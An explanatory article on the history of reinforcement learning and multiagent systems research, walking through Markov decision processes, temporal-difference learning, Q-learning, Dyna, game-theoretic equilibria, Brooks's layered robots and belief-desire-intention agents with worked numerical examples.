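# How reinforcement learning and multiagent systems research shaped early autonomous agents

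## What researchers meant by an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a system that senses and acts on its environment to meet its goals without step-by-step human direction. Examples include a robot that finds its own way to a charging point and a program that bids in online auctions for its owner. Most of the working ideas about such systems date from between about 1980 and the mid-2000s, and they came from two lines of research that began separately. Reinforcement learning, which means learning what to do by trial and error from rewards that may arrive late, explained how a single agent can improve at a task. Research on multiagent systems, in which several agents interact whether or not they share goals, explained how agents can divide work, bargain and keep to rules. The multiagent line grew out of distributed artificial intelligence, whose founders agreed at a workshop in 1980 to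 study how intelligent problem solvers could coordinate, and to leave to others the question of how to spread computation across many machines.

### From separate parts to a whole agent

According to *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998), artificial intelligence researchers before the 1980s mostly studied learning, reasoning, problem solving and vision in isolation. They expected to make faster progress that way and assumed that joining the finished parts into one agent would be straightforward. This assumption held up poorly. Planning programs, which worked out a full course of action before taking the first step, did reasonably well in toy worlds but could not be relied on to produce an answer in time when the world kept changing. That failure led researchers back to the neglected question of how to design a whole agent.

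The shift was probably slower than this account suggests. Nearly a decade later, Stone (2007), in *Learning and Multiagent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, still found that much past work had focused on either abstract reasoning unconnected to sensor data or interpreting the sensor data itself. He wrote that an active group within the field had "in recent years" been building complete agents, which sense, decide and then act. He also quoted the computer scientist Daphne Koller's 2001 complaint that researchers divide a problem into pieces, which then grow further apart as work on each advances.

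Researchers disagreed about what counted as an agent, as Jennings and colleagues acknowledge. They define an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. *Situated* means that the system takes in information from its surroundings and can change them by acting. *Autonomous* means that it acts without direct intervention by people or other agents and controls its own actions and internal state. *Flexible* means that it is responsive, noticing changes and reacting to them in time; proactive, pursuing goals and taking the initiative where appropriate; and social, able to interact with other agents and people when its own work or theirs requires it.

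Two familiar systems fall outside this definition. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised doctors on infections, had no contact with any environment, because a user typed in the findings and someone else acted on the advice. A thermostat is situated and autonomous, since it senses the temperature and switches the heating without help. Jennings and colleagues exclude it because it lacks flexibility, and they exclude control systems as complex as those of a nuclear reactor for the same reason.

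In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent much more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Even a clock counts, as a degenerate case. So does a medical diagnosis system, whose perceptions are symptoms and patients' answers and whose actions are questions, tests and treatments. MYCIN would therefore be an agent under this definition but not under the stricter one. Russell and Norvig regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents, and this seems the sensible way to treat the dispute. The stricter definition would also exclude a robot that learns its way through a maze if it had no means of dealing with other agents, yet reinforcement learning researchers routinely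 called such learners agents.

### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomous" caused more lasting trouble, because people used it for two different properties. Jennings and colleagues use it to mean freedom from intervention, and they compare agents with objects, the self-contained units that make up large programs. An object's available procedure runs whenever another object calls it, whereas an agent receives a request and may refuse it if the action does not serve its interests. This difference matters when separate organisations build the agents, because the agents may not share a goal.

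Others, as Jennings and colleagues note, used the word in a stronger sense, for systems that learn from experience. Russell and Norvig hold that a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Suppose a clockmaker knew that a clock's owner would fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and built in a mechanism to reset the hands that day. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the clockmaker. They also give the example of a dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Built-in behaviour works only as long as the assumptions behind it hold. Russell and Norvig still think it reasonable for the designer to supply some initial knowledge as well as the ability to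 learn, because an agent with neither experience nor built-in knowledge could only act at random.

An agent can have either property without the other. A chess program that looked up every move in a prepared table would need no human help during the game, but Russell and Norvig would grant it no autonomy. A robot that learned quickly but stopped to ask permission before each step would have autonomy in their sense, but it would need a human throughout.

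Multiagent researchers largely took agents' independence for granted and studied how independent agents should deal with one another. Reinforcement learning researchers studied how agents learn from experience. Stone remarks that the premise of reinforcement learning exactly matches the idea of an agent, because the learner gathers its own training data by acting. The division between the fields was always rough. By 1998 Jennings and colleagues had already reported experiments in which negotiating agents learned, and in 2007 Stone argued that agents in the real world would need both learning and interaction.

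Neither sense of "autonomous" meant that an agent could choose its own goals. The agents that Jennings and colleagues describe pursue objectives fixed when they are designed, and a reinforcement learner learns to maximize a reward that comes from outside it.

### One agent: the Markov decision process

To study learning from experience precisely, researchers needed a mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings. They adopted the Markov decision process from optimal control theory. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office.

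At each step the robot is in some *state*, here the charge of its battery, which is either high or low. It chooses an *action*, which can be to search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go home and recharge. It then receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. Each can is worth 1. Searching on a low battery may run it flat, in which case someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols. To allow for arithmetic, this example assumes that a completed search yields an average of two cans, that a period of waiting yields an average of one, and that a search has an even chance of using up a level of charge.

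| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | High | 0.5 | 2 |
| High | Search | Low | 0.5 | 2 |
| High | Wait | High | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Low | 0.5 | 2 |
| Low | Search | High, after a rescue | 0.5 | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | High | 1 | 0 |

These seven rows are the entire model. It is a Markov decision process because the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto see this as a restriction on how one describes the state, more than on the process itself. If old batteries drained faster, the state would have to include the battery's age as well as whether its charge was "high" or "low".

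A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy, and so is "search when high, wait when low". Comparing them takes a single figure for a stream of rewards that may never end, and *discounting* supplies it. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards weigh almost as much as near ones.

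Take γ = 0.9 and the policy that recharges when the battery is low. Write V for the expected discounted sum from a given state onwards. The table then gives two equations:

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(high) + 0.5 V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

Their solution is about 13.8 for the high state and 12.4 for the low one. A robot that always waits when its battery is low collects one can per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from the low state. A robot that keeps searching gets only 6.25 from there, because of the rescues. So recharging is best, although it brings no immediate reward.

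A short-sighted robot, with a discount rate of γ = 0, compares only immediate rewards, which are 1 for waiting, 0 for recharging and an average of −0.5 for searching. On a low battery it therefore waits indefinitely instead of recharging. With these numbers, the best policy switches from waiting to recharging when γ rises above two thirds. The designer's choice of discount rate thus partly determines how the robot behaves, even without any explicit instruction about recharging.

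The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens and defines the agent's task. Sutton and Barto always treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it takes place inside a robot's casing, because the agent must not be able to change its task at will. They concede that states, actions and rewards may not be a useful way to represent every problem of learning to make decisions.

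The calculation above also required the table, which a learning agent usually doesn't have at the start. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of the period, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state from experience alone.

### Several agents: games and equilibrium

In a Markov decision process there is one decision maker, and the people in the robot's office are part of the environment. This is a poor description when those people have their own aims and choose their actions accordingly, so multiagent researchers borrowed from game theory for such cases. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a normal-form game by a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Game theory suits multiagent systems, which the book describes as autonomous entities with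 different information, diverging interests, or both.

Their opening example has two people sharing a network. Correct software slows down when the network is congested, and defective software does not. If both users run the correct version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the defective version, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one runs the defective version, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds. Payoffs are delays with a minus sign, and user A's payoff comes first in each cell.

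| | User B: correct | User B: defective |
|---|---|---|
| **User A: correct** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **User A: defective** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. (Game theorists usually say "strategy" where reinforcement learning researchers say "policy".) If both users run correct software, either could cut their own delay from 1 to 0 by switching to defective software. If only one runs correct software, that user could cut their delay from 4 to 3 by switching. If both run defective software, a user who switched back alone would raise their delay from 3 to 4, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves both users worse off than if both ran correct software.

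This game, better known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows that an equilibrium can be stable against changes by one agent at a time without being good for anybody. The definition also does not explain how agents would reach an equilibrium. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that restraint may appear if the same two users repeat the game forever, or for an uncertain number of rounds.

In a *common-interest game*, all players always receive the same payoff. An example is two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules, who both do well if they pick the same side of the road and badly if they do not. Both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, so the drivers still have to settle on one. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, each of two players shows heads or tails, and one takes both coins if the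 faces match while the other takes them if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the loser would always rather have shown the other face. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise in this way. The network game is a *general-sum game*, in which the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed.

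### Timeline, 1959 to 2002

Reinforcement learning has older roots than multiagent systems research. It goes back to a checkers program that predates the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence by two decades.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Arthur Samuel publishes his work on a checkers program that improves by adjusting how it evaluates positions. |
| 1980 | Researchers meet at MIT for the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence. |
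| 1983 | Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson publish a learning controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, with failure as its only feedback. |
| 1986 | Rodney Brooks publishes a robot control system built from layers of simple behaviours, without symbolic reasoning. |
| 1989 | Chris Watkins introduces Q-learning in his doctoral thesis. |
| 1992 | Gerald Tesauro reports on TD-Gammon, a program that learns backgammon by playing against itself. |
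| 1994 | Michael Littman proposes the Markov game, a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own actions and reward, as a framework for learning. |
| 1997 | The first RoboCup, a soccer tournament for robots and simulated players, takes place in Nagoya. |
| 1998 | The journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* begins publication, and its first volume carries the definition of an agent by Jennings and colleagues. |
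| 2002 | The first International Joint Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems meets in Bologna. |

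## How an agent learns from delayed reward

Without a table of probabilities and rewards, the can-collecting robot has to learn by trial whether recharging is worthwhile. This is hard because the benefit arrives some steps later, mixed with the effects of whatever else the robot has done since. Researchers overcame this difficulty by combining three lines of work that had little contact before the late 1980s: the psychology of trial and error, the mathematics of optimal control, and a method of learning predictions from later predictions.

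### How trial and error dropped out of machine learning

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a given situation if satisfaction followed it before, and less likely if discomfort did. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea in computing to a 1948 report in which Alan Turing sketched a machine with pleasure and pain signals. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a neural network that learned by trial and error, but their next paper dealt entirely with classifying patterns and generalising from them, and most of the field also turned to those problems.

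In *supervised learning*, a program receives examples with correct answers and adjusts itself to bring its own answers closer to them. Many researchers mistook this for trial and error, which Andrew Barto blames partly on the word "error". A reward gives less information than a correct answer. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto compares it to a film's score on a review website, which reflects how many critics liked the film but not what would have improved it. The filmmaker can only make a different film and see how it scores. A program learning from reward likewise has to *explore*, which means trying actions other than the one that looks best so far.

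A. Harry Klopf, a senior scientist with the US Air Force, pushed research back towards trial and error. He thought that individual neurons are hedonists, each working to get more of something like pleasure and less of something like pain. He also argued that living things try to maximise something, rejecting the common view that they mainly keep their internal conditions steady. In a 2025 interview, Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton recalled that Klopf was disappointed to see machine learning turn into pattern recognition and lose "the idea of agents that could learn". Klopf got the Air Force to fund a project on his theory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

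Barto started there as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977. Sutton had found Klopf's work in the library at Stanford and written to him, and he arrived soon after Barto as a graduate student. Barto remembers about five years of nearly complete freedom, in which they only had to send reports to the Air Force. The National Science Foundation paid for later work. After examining Klopf's theory, Sutton and Barto rejected parts of it but kept the distinction between maximising reward and correcting errors. They dedicate their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, to his memory (Sutton and Barto, 2016, draft of the second edition). Barto tells the story in an essay that argues for public funding of basic research, so he has a reason to stress the freedom. The early neglect of the group's work is easier to confirm, because Barto's citation record shows that other researchers cited its papers very little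 at first.

### Samuel, Minsky and the assignment of credit

The law of effect is simplest to apply when each action has its own prompt reward. But in checkers, a player makes dozens of moves before winning or losing. The problem of working out which actions in a sequence deserve credit or blame for a later result is called *credit assignment* over time. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named it in 1961.

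Arthur Samuel had already built a partial answer into his checkers program of 1959. The program used a formula, which Samuel called a scoring polynomial, to rate any board position from its features. To choose a move, it looked some moves ahead, scored the positions at the end of each line of play, and carried those scores back to the current position, assuming that it would always pick the highest score available and that its opponent would always pick the lowest. This gave the current position a "backed-up score". The program then adjusted the formula so that its direct score for the position came closer to the backed-up one.

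Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored each position based on the positions it led to, long before the game ended. By playing against itself, the program learned to beat Samuel, although according to Barto it never reached the level of expert players.

### The pole-balancer: an actor and a critic

The Massachusetts group came to the same idea from another direction. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) worked on balancing a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had tried a trial-and-error program on the same task in 1968. At each moment the learner receives four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Its only guidance on which way to push is a failure signal when the pole falls past a critical angle or the cart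 hits the end of its track, and the push that caused the failure may have come many steps earlier.

The system has two parts. The *actor* holds the policy and chooses the pushes. The *critic* learns to predict, from the current state, how much reward or penalty lies ahead. One step of learning goes like this:

1. The actor observes the state and chooses a push, with some randomness so that it tries alternatives.
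2. The cart and pole move to a new state, and the failure signal either comes or does not.
3. The critic compares its prediction for the new state with its prediction for the old one, adds any failure signal, and passes the resulting number to the actor.
4. If the number is positive, the actor becomes more likely to make the same push in the same state. If it is negative, the actor becomes less likely to do so.
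5. The critic uses the same number to correct its earlier prediction.

In the notation that later became standard, the number is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the old state, s′ the new one, r the reward received in between, γ the discount rate and V the critic's prediction. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that failure counts as −1, γ is 0.9, and the critic predicts −0.5 for a leaning pole and −0.1 for one that is nearly upright. A push that rights the leaning pole gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.1) − (−0.5) = 0.41. The actor strengthens that push although the environment has supplied no reward at all. A push that lets the leaning pole drop gives −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5, because nothing follows a failure, and the actor weakens it.

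In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) explains that the actor responds only to the signal that follows its latest action, but still comes to serve a long-term objective because that signal already includes the critic's prediction of future reward. The idea came from research on animal learning, in which an event that reliably predicts a reward begins to act as a reward itself.

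The pair of elements learned to balance the pole with the failure signal as its only training information. However, the demonstration covered only one task and did not explain why the method worked. Five years later, Sutton acknowledged that nobody understood it theoretically.

### Learning from the next prediction

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) studied the pole-balancer's critic on its own, as a method of prediction. His example is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and then corrects all the week's forecasts against the actual weather. A *temporal-difference* learner corrects Monday's forecast on Tuesday, using Tuesday's forecast. If Monday's forecast was a 50 per cent chance of rain and Tuesday's is 75 per cent, it raises its forecasts for days like Monday.

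With rewards and discounting included, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is δ again. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

A corridor with three states illustrates the rule. The agent always moves forward and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the last state, which ends the run. No other step gives a reward. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and every value starts at 0.

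| | First state | Middle state | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each run extends the reward's effect back by one state. On the first run, only the last state's value changes, moving halfway from 0 to 1. On the second run, the agent steps from the middle state into the last state, which is now worth 0.5, so the middle state's value moves halfway from 0 to 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), reaching 0.225. The first state's value stays at 0 until the third run, because the middle state was still worth 0 when the agent passed through it on the second.

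Sutton uses a game to show why learning from a guess can be better than waiting for the real outcome. A player knows that one position is bad because it has led to defeat nine times in ten. The player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and then wins. A conventional learner would rate the unfamiliar position as winning because of the final result, whereas a temporal-difference learner would rate it as poor because it led to the bad position. The temporal-difference learner is probably right, since the win was luck.

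He then tested the claim on a random walk. A marker starts in the middle of a row of seven states and steps left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The learner estimates the probability of finishing on the right from each of the five inner states, where the correct answers run from 1/6 to 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared a family of methods that differ in one number, λ. When a prediction changes, the methods also adjust the predictions made earlier in the same walk, multiplying the adjustment by λ for each step back. They adjust only the latest prediction when λ = 0, as in the corridor, and all of them equally when λ = 1, which gives the same result as conventional supervised learning.

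When the learners went through each training set repeatedly until their estimates settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1, the conventional method, gave the largest. The conventional method fits the ten walks in a training set best, but such a small sample may be unrepresentative, and fitting it closely makes predictions of future walks worse. When each learner went through the data only once, the best value was about 0.3, because λ = 0 carries information back too slowly, and the conventional method still had the largest error.

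Sutton also proved that when the λ = 0 method's predictions are linear in suitable features of the state, they converge on average to the correct values for any process of this kind that eventually ends. By his account, this was the first such proof for any temporal-difference method. He also described how the approach can fail. If the bad position in his game always led to a win when the player reached it from the unfamiliar one, a learner that judged the unfamiliar position by the bad one would be misled. In Markov decision process terms, the state description would omit relevant information.

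Findings in neuroscience later supported the psychological side of the work. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found that dopamine-producing neurons fire in bursts when a reward is unexpected, and that the bursts move to earlier cues as the animal learns to expect the reward. Barto points out that the temporal-difference error, δ, behaves in much the same way.

### Bellman's equations without the table

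Researchers in optimal control had studied delayed consequences since the 1950s. Their main tool was *dynamic programming*, developed by the mathematician Richard Bellman. It relies on the fact that the value of a state under a given policy equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The two equations for the robot's high and low battery have this form. Dynamic programming uses the full table of probabilities to solve such equations for every state, usually by sweeping through all the states repeatedly.

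Samuel's backing-up of scores is the same operation as Bellman's, but Barto has found no sign that either man referred to the other's work. Checkers had little to do with the problems that interested Bellman, and people who studied learning saw little use in Bellman's method, which worked backwards from the end and required complete knowledge of the problem in advance.

In 1989, *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, by Barto, Sutton and Watkins, described temporal-difference learning as dynamic programming that uses experience in place of the table of transition probabilities and rewards. Ideally, a critic would compare its value for a state with the expected reward and the expected value of the next state. It cannot compute these expectations without the table, so it uses the reward it has just received and the value of the state it has just reached. Any single sample may be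 far off, but small corrections over many visits average out the random variation.

Chris Watkins had reached this view while working at a Philips research laboratory in England, before finishing his doctorate. On his history page, *Reinforcement Learning*, he recalls interrupting a speaker at a 1987 workshop in California to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had all been done. Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some papers, including the one on pole-balancing, which Watkins read repeatedly on the flight home. It struck him as highly original and unconnected to any theory he knew. In the company library, he found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. Its methods required knowing the whole decision process. Watkins asked what a small animal living inside such a process could learn if it saw only one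 state at a time.

### Q-learning and its guarantee

The simplest of his answers, which he submitted in his thesis in May 1989, was *Q-learning*. Where the pole-balancer stores a policy and a set of predictions separately, Q-learning stores one number, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent changes one entry:

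Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over all the actions b available in the new state. To act on what it has learned, the agent picks the action with the highest number.

In the corridor, where there was only one action, this is the same as the temporal-difference update. The maximum matters once the agent has a choice of actions. Suppose the agent can also step backwards, and that after three runs the last state has a value of 0.875 for going forward and 0 for going back. On the fourth run the agent enters the last state and, as an experiment, steps back. Q-learning still updates the value of going forward from the middle state towards 0.9 × 0.875, because it uses the highest action value in the last state, whichever action the agent takes there. A critic that learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour would, over time, lower the values of the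 states that lead to such detours. An agent using Q-learning can therefore learn about the best policy while following a more exploratory one.

Watkins sketched a proof that the estimates converge to the true values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, wrote to point out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability one, and the two published a corrected proof in 1992. It requires the following:

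- The process has finitely many states and actions, with fixed probabilities, bounded rewards and a discount rate below 1.
- The agent keeps a separate entry for every action in every state.
- It goes on trying every action in every state without end.
- For each entry, the learning rates used on successive updates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition requires a learning rate that falls, but not too fast, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum lets an estimate recover from any starting error, and the finite sum of squares lets the effects of chance die away. A constant rate of 0.5 breaks the condition, which does no harm in the corridor, where nothing is random, but in the robot's office the estimates would keep fluctuating indefinitely.

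Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, call the requirement that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often a weak condition, because any algorithm that could solve the problem would have to meet it. That is fair mathematically, but the requirement is demanding in practice, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent eventually learns the best actions, with no bound on how long that takes.

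### Dyna: planning with a learned model

Q-learning uses each piece of experience once and then discards it. Sutton addressed this with Dyna, an architecture he described in 1990. A Dyna agent records what has followed each action in each state and uses this record as a *model* of the world. Between real steps, the agent plans by learning from simulated ones. It picks a state and an action, looks up in the model what would follow, and applies the same learning rule as it would to a real event.

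In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested planning with imaginary steps on a six-by-nine grid maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. He used an actor-critic learner and averaged the results over 100 runs. With 100 imaginary steps for every real one, the agent was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without imaginary steps, it improved far more slowly. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, as in the corridor, while the planning agent had already worked out good moves across much of the maze.

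A model can also go out of date. In another experiment, Sutton let three Dyna agents learn a short route, then blocked it after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The actor-critic version earned almost no reward after that. Two versions based on Q-learning found the new route after about 800 steps. He then ran a test in which he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route intact. Only one agent found the shortcut, a Q-learner with an *exploration bonus*. This bonus is an extra imaginary reward for an action, and it grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried that action. The other agents had no reason to look for a shortcut, because the route they knew still worked.

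Before the shortcut opened, the agent with the bonus collected rewards at a slightly lower rate than it could have, because it kept leaving the good path to check other squares. Sutton noted that in a world that never changes, the agent would do worse with the bonus than without it. The right amount of exploration depends on how likely the world is to change, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

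### The appeal of a whole agent with a goal

By the 1990s, these methods suited what many researchers wanted from an agent. Barto links the rising interest in reinforcement learning to a new emphasis on "embedded agents", which must act under time pressure and learn without a teacher. Planning programs had done badly under these conditions. Reinforcement learning combined sensing, deciding, acting and improving in one goal-directed loop from the start. The learner also met Russell and Norvig's test of autonomy, because its own experience shaped its behavior.

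Reinforcement learning also appealed to designers because they could state what a task was for without knowing how to do it. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks on two legs. An engineer may be unable to specify how each limb should move, but can specify that the robot should go forward, keep its balance and avoid damaging itself. The learner works out the movements. This depends on choosing rewards that capture the task's purpose, and it is easy to choose badly.

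Recognition came late. Barto and Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, more than forty years after the pole-balancer.

### Large state spaces, costly exploration and a fixed world

The size of the table was the most obvious limit. Cutting each of the pole-balancer's four measurements into ten intervals gives 10,000 states, and a machine with eight such measurements would have 100 million. Bellman had called this growth the curse of dimensionality. A learner can avoid some of it by considering only the states that come up, as Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program and a later elevator controller did in problems with too many states to go through one by one. It can also replace the table with a formula or a neural network that applies what is learned in one state to similar ones. The convergence proof does not cover that case, and Sutton and colleagues conceded in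 1991 that nobody yet knew how far the guarantee extended, even when the values were a simple weighted sum of features.

Exploration caused problems that more memory could not fix. The pole-balancer learns which pushes are dangerous by dropping the pole, but this kind of failure is much less acceptable for a walking robot. Even where mistakes do no harm, random exploration can be wasteful. Watkins shows his students a Q-learner on a grid of 500 by 500 squares that acts at random one time in ten. Partway through training, it has settled into habitual paths that are not the best ones and has spent much of its time in regions where it still has no useful policy. If every value starts out too high, the agent keeps exploring because untried actions look promising. That works on the grid, but Watkins regards it as undesirable in a larger world. He considers reinforcement learning to be half an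 algorithm, with the control of exploration as the missing half.

The theory also assumed that the environment's rules do not change. Q-learning's guarantee holds for one agent facing fixed probabilities, and the proof requires a falling learning rate, which makes the agent respond more and more slowly if those probabilities change. The blocked maze changed only once, so an agent that kept learning could catch up. An environment that contains another learner may never stop changing, since the other learner adjusts to whatever the first one does.

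## How multiagent systems research made agents decide, divide work and bargain

Multiagent researchers built agents that handled changing worlds, and the other agents in them, almost entirely without learning. Programmers wrote down how an agent should choose its next action, how a group should divide its work and what an agent could offer in a bargain. Much of this work began as a reaction to the slow planning programs of the 1970s.

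### Why the plan came too late

Most of those programs followed STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s. A planner of this kind has a description of the world in logic, a list of actions, and a search procedure. The list gives the conditions each action requires, the facts it makes false and the facts it makes true. For the can-collecting robot, "pick up the can" requires the robot to be at the desk with an empty gripper and the can to be on the desk. Afterwards the gripper is no longer empty, the can is no longer on the desk, and the robot is holding it. Given a goal such as "every can is in the bin", the planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it from the current state.

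This is planning from first principles, because the program works out a new plan for each goal. The number of candidate plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at every step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need one second for the six-step sequences and more than eleven days for the twelve-step ones. Real planners skipped most of the candidates, but this only made them fast enough for toy problems, such as a few blocks on a table, and not for realistic ones. In the 1980s David Chapman showed that planning from first principles is in many circumstances undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle in every case whether a plan exists.

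Jennings and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption of *calculative rationality*. A program is calculatively rational if the action it eventually chooses would have been the best one when it started computing. A delay does no harm when the program is working with a table of blocks that nobody else touches, but in an office somebody may have thrown the can away while the program was computing.

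### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, did without the plan. Conventional robot controllers passed information from perception to a model of the world, then to a planner, then to the motors. Brooks instead divided the controller into layers, each responsible for an activity. His 1986 design starts with avoiding objects, then adds wandering, exploring and building maps, with more abstract activities above them. Each layer continually turns sensor readings into actions without search or symbolic reasoning. The layers run at the same time, and one can suppress the output of another. Brooks called this the *subsumption architecture*.

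A can-collecting robot might have three layers. The lowest turns it away from anything too close, the next makes it wander, and the top one steers it towards any can its camera detects. When a can comes into view, the top layer suppresses the wandering. If a person then steps in front of the robot, the lowest layer turns it at once, because there is no plan to revise first.

Brooks's laboratory built Herbert, a robot that roamed the offices and took away soda cans. It was very unreliable, and there is no record of it completing a whole retrieval without a fault. Yet a decade later, no other robot of the same design had matched it.

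Some of the reasons were architectural. A robot with no model of the world must decide using only what it finds in its immediate surroundings, so it tends to take a short-term view. Its overall behaviour emerges from the interaction of its layers, and the designer can discover that behaviour only by building the robot and watching it. Jennings and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten layers, beyond which the interactions become too complex to understand. Upper layers also interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change near the bottom could force a redesign of the whole controller.

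Jennings and colleagues add that it is hard to see how a purely reactive agent could learn, which seems too strong. A trained Q-learner also acts by looking up the current state, without a plan, so an agent can be reactive and still have learned its reactions. The early layered robots lacked a reward to learn from.

By the early 1990s most researchers accepted that few problems suited either a pure planner or a pure reactor, and they built hybrids. Three layers were usually enough: a reactive one for raw sensor input, a middle one that reasoned about the world in symbols, and a top one that represented other agents and their goals. Hybrids also needed a way to settle which layer should prevail. In TouringMachines, for example, every layer constantly produced suggested actions, and a separate set of control rules determined which ones the agent carried out.

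### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Another group of researchers based their design on the philosophy of human action. Michael Bratman had argued that an intention is more than a strong wish, because a person who has decided on a course of action treats it as settled when making further decisions. Someone who intends to catch the noon train doesn't weigh up invitations to lunch. This helps a program with limited time, because each intention reduces the number of options it has to consider.

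A *belief-desire-intention agent* keeps three kinds of record. Its beliefs are its information about the world. Its desires are the states of affairs it might choose to bring about, and its intentions are the ones it has chosen and committed resources to. The best-known implementation is probably the Procedural Reasoning System, which picks from a library of plans that programmers wrote beforehand and so avoids most of the search that made the planners impractical.

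Suppose that the office robot intends to fetch a can from the meeting room and also to be back at its charger by five o'clock. One cycle might run as follows:

1. The robot reads its sensors and updates its beliefs. The meeting room door is now shut, and it is half past four.
2. It checks its intentions against these beliefs. It cannot open doors, so it drops the plan to enter the meeting room. It keeps the intention to recharge.
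3. It lists its options, which are to wait by the door, to search the kitchen, or to search the building across the yard.
4. It filters them. A trip across the yard would take an hour and clash with the recharging, so the robot rules it out without working out the details.
5. It adopts the intention to search the kitchen, and picks a stored plan for doing so.
6. It carries out the first step of that plan and returns to its sensors.

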